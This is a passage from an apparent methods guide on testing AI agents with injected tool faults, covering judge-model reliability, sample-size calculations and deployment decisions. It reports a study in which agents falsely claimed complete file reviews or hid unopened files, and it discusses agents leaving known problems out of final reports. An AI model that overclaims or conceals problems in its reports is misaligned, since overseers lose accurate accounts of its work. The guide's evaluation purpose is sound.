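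Kraishan found the same problem when comparing a judge model with a human. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.47 when they had to decide whether the agent ignored a problem, acknowledged it or explained it away. It rose to 0.69 when they only had to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. A team should therefore use code to check end states and numerical answers, and ask judge models only narrow questions. People should label a sample of runs without seeing the judge's labels, because two judge models can agree and both be wrong.

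Timing is also hard to grade automatically. In a study by He, Dong and colleagues, automated analysis could identify whether an agent had relied on a false value but couldn't reliably find the step where it first did so. A person should check that step in any run the team uses as evidence that an agent ignored warnings.

### Agents that notice a problem and say nothing

An agent's actions may show that it noticed a problem even when it doesn't mention it. For example, if an agent counts the orders after fetching them in 10% of fault-free runs and 45% of runs with missing rows, then the missing rows prompted a check in about 35% of the runs that had them, whether or not the agent mentioned them.

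The team can also copy a run just after the fault and ask the copy whether any recent result looks wrong. This doesn't disturb the original, but the question may prompt the copy to notice an error the agent had missed, so the answers show only what the agent can detect when asked. The team should ask the same question in fault-free runs to measure false alarms.

Some agents mention a problem during the run but leave it out of the final report. The team can find these cases by comparing the report with the log. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison for 1,140 file reviews by 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. No tools were broken, and the files fit within each model's context window.

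In 774 reviews, the agent left at least one file unopened, where a file counted as opened if even one line unique to it reached the agent. In 622 of those reviews (80%), the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it had left files unopened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

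The judge model in that study received the final report and a list of the files the agent had opened, which the researchers' code had compiled from the log. The researchers also tested the planted defects beforehand by giving a model only the relevant files. The model reported every defect, and it stopped reporting a defect once the researchers removed it. A team can check its quiet faults the same way.

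The log shows that an agent received a defective line, but not whether it noticed the defect. Failing to report the defect is evidence of concealment only if the agent's text or actions show that it had noticed it.

### Step 5: run enough trials

Suppose an agent notices 59% of wrong values, and the team wants to know whether a new scaffold raises this to 70%. The number of independent faulted trials needed for each scaffold is

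n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.85 × (0.242 + 0.210) / 0.0121, or about 293.

Repeated trials of the same task aren't independent, because some faults are easier to notice than others. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks. With m trials per task and a correlation of ρ, the team has to multiply the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. These are the approximate requirements for each scaffold when ρ is 0.2:

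| Trials per task | Total trials | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 293 | 293 |
| 3 | 410 | 137 |
| 5 | 527 | 105 |
| 10 | 820 | 82 |
| 20 | 1,406 | 70 |

Running more trials per task can't make up for having too few tasks. If results from the same task have a correlation of 0.2, even unlimited trials on 24 tasks give no more information than 120 independent trials would.

The correlation between runs of the same task can also be higher. Kraishan's 374 runs with a wrong value covered 24 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the rate of noticing it was 46% to 71%. That width implies a correlation of about 0.38, so the 374 runs give about as much information as 57 independent ones. At that correlation, the team would need about 1,300 trials per scaffold, with ten trials per task. A small pilot can give a rough estimate of the correlation before the team commits to a full test.

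The figure of 820 assumes that the two scaffolds get different tasks. If both get the same tasks with the same faults, differences in task difficulty partly cancel out. In the best case, where the new scaffold helps equally on every task, about 234 trials per scaffold would be enough. The number needed rises toward 820 if the new scaffold helps much more on some tasks than on others.

The team also needs fault-free trials of both scaffolds. If reports of problems rise by 11 points in those runs too, the new scaffold may only have made the agent more likely to report problems whether or not they exist.

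An error can be loud or quiet, passing or permanent, and early or late, and the agent may or may not have another route, which makes 16 combinations. Testing them all at 820 trials each would take more than 13,000 trials per scaffold. It is more practical to run 820 trials on each of the few combinations that matter most and use small samples of the rest to look for serious failures.

A small sample without failures is weak evidence of safety. If none of 60 independent runs ends in a harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. It takes about 300 such runs to lower that limit to 1%.

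### What each result would justify

The acceptable failure rate depends on the cost of a failure, so the team should set it before seeing the results.

| Result | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| The agent recovers or reports the problem honestly in nearly every run, and even the upper limit on harmful failures is acceptable | No change |
| Most misses involve one kind of fault that code can detect, such as missing rows | Add a check to the tool |
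| Misses are varied, or reports leave out known problems, and a monitor catches them without spoiling many good runs | Add an outside monitor |
| The agent takes irreversible actions based on false data, or false reports remain too common after the fixes | No unattended use |

After adding a check or monitor, the team should repeat the test on new tasks. It should also do so after changing the model, because recovery may not improve as fast as ordinary performance. Among six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point gain in success when there were no faults, but only a 5-point gain in recovery.

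### What injected faults cannot show

Injecting faults tests how an agent responds to a problem, but not how often that problem occurs. Suppose an agent gives a false answer in 38% of runs with partial data. Partial data then causes false answers in about 0.2% of all runs if it occurs in one run in 200, and in nearly 4% if it occurs in one run in ten. The team has to estimate the frequency from real use. Error logs don't record faults that raise no error, so the team needs to compare a random sample of tool results with their sources.

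Natural faults can also occur together. An outage may disable both a tool and its backup, but most injection tests break one tool and leave the alternative working. Tests on live services can help. Woo and colleagues point to MCP-Atlas, which runs tasks on production servers that return real rate limits and mismatched data formats.

Testing with broken tools also doesn't show how well an agent catches its own mistakes, such as using the wrong dates for a quarter. The incomplete file reviews, for example, happened with every tool working. To measure these mistakes, the team can check the fault-free runs from step 1 for wrong answers and for claims that conflict with the log.
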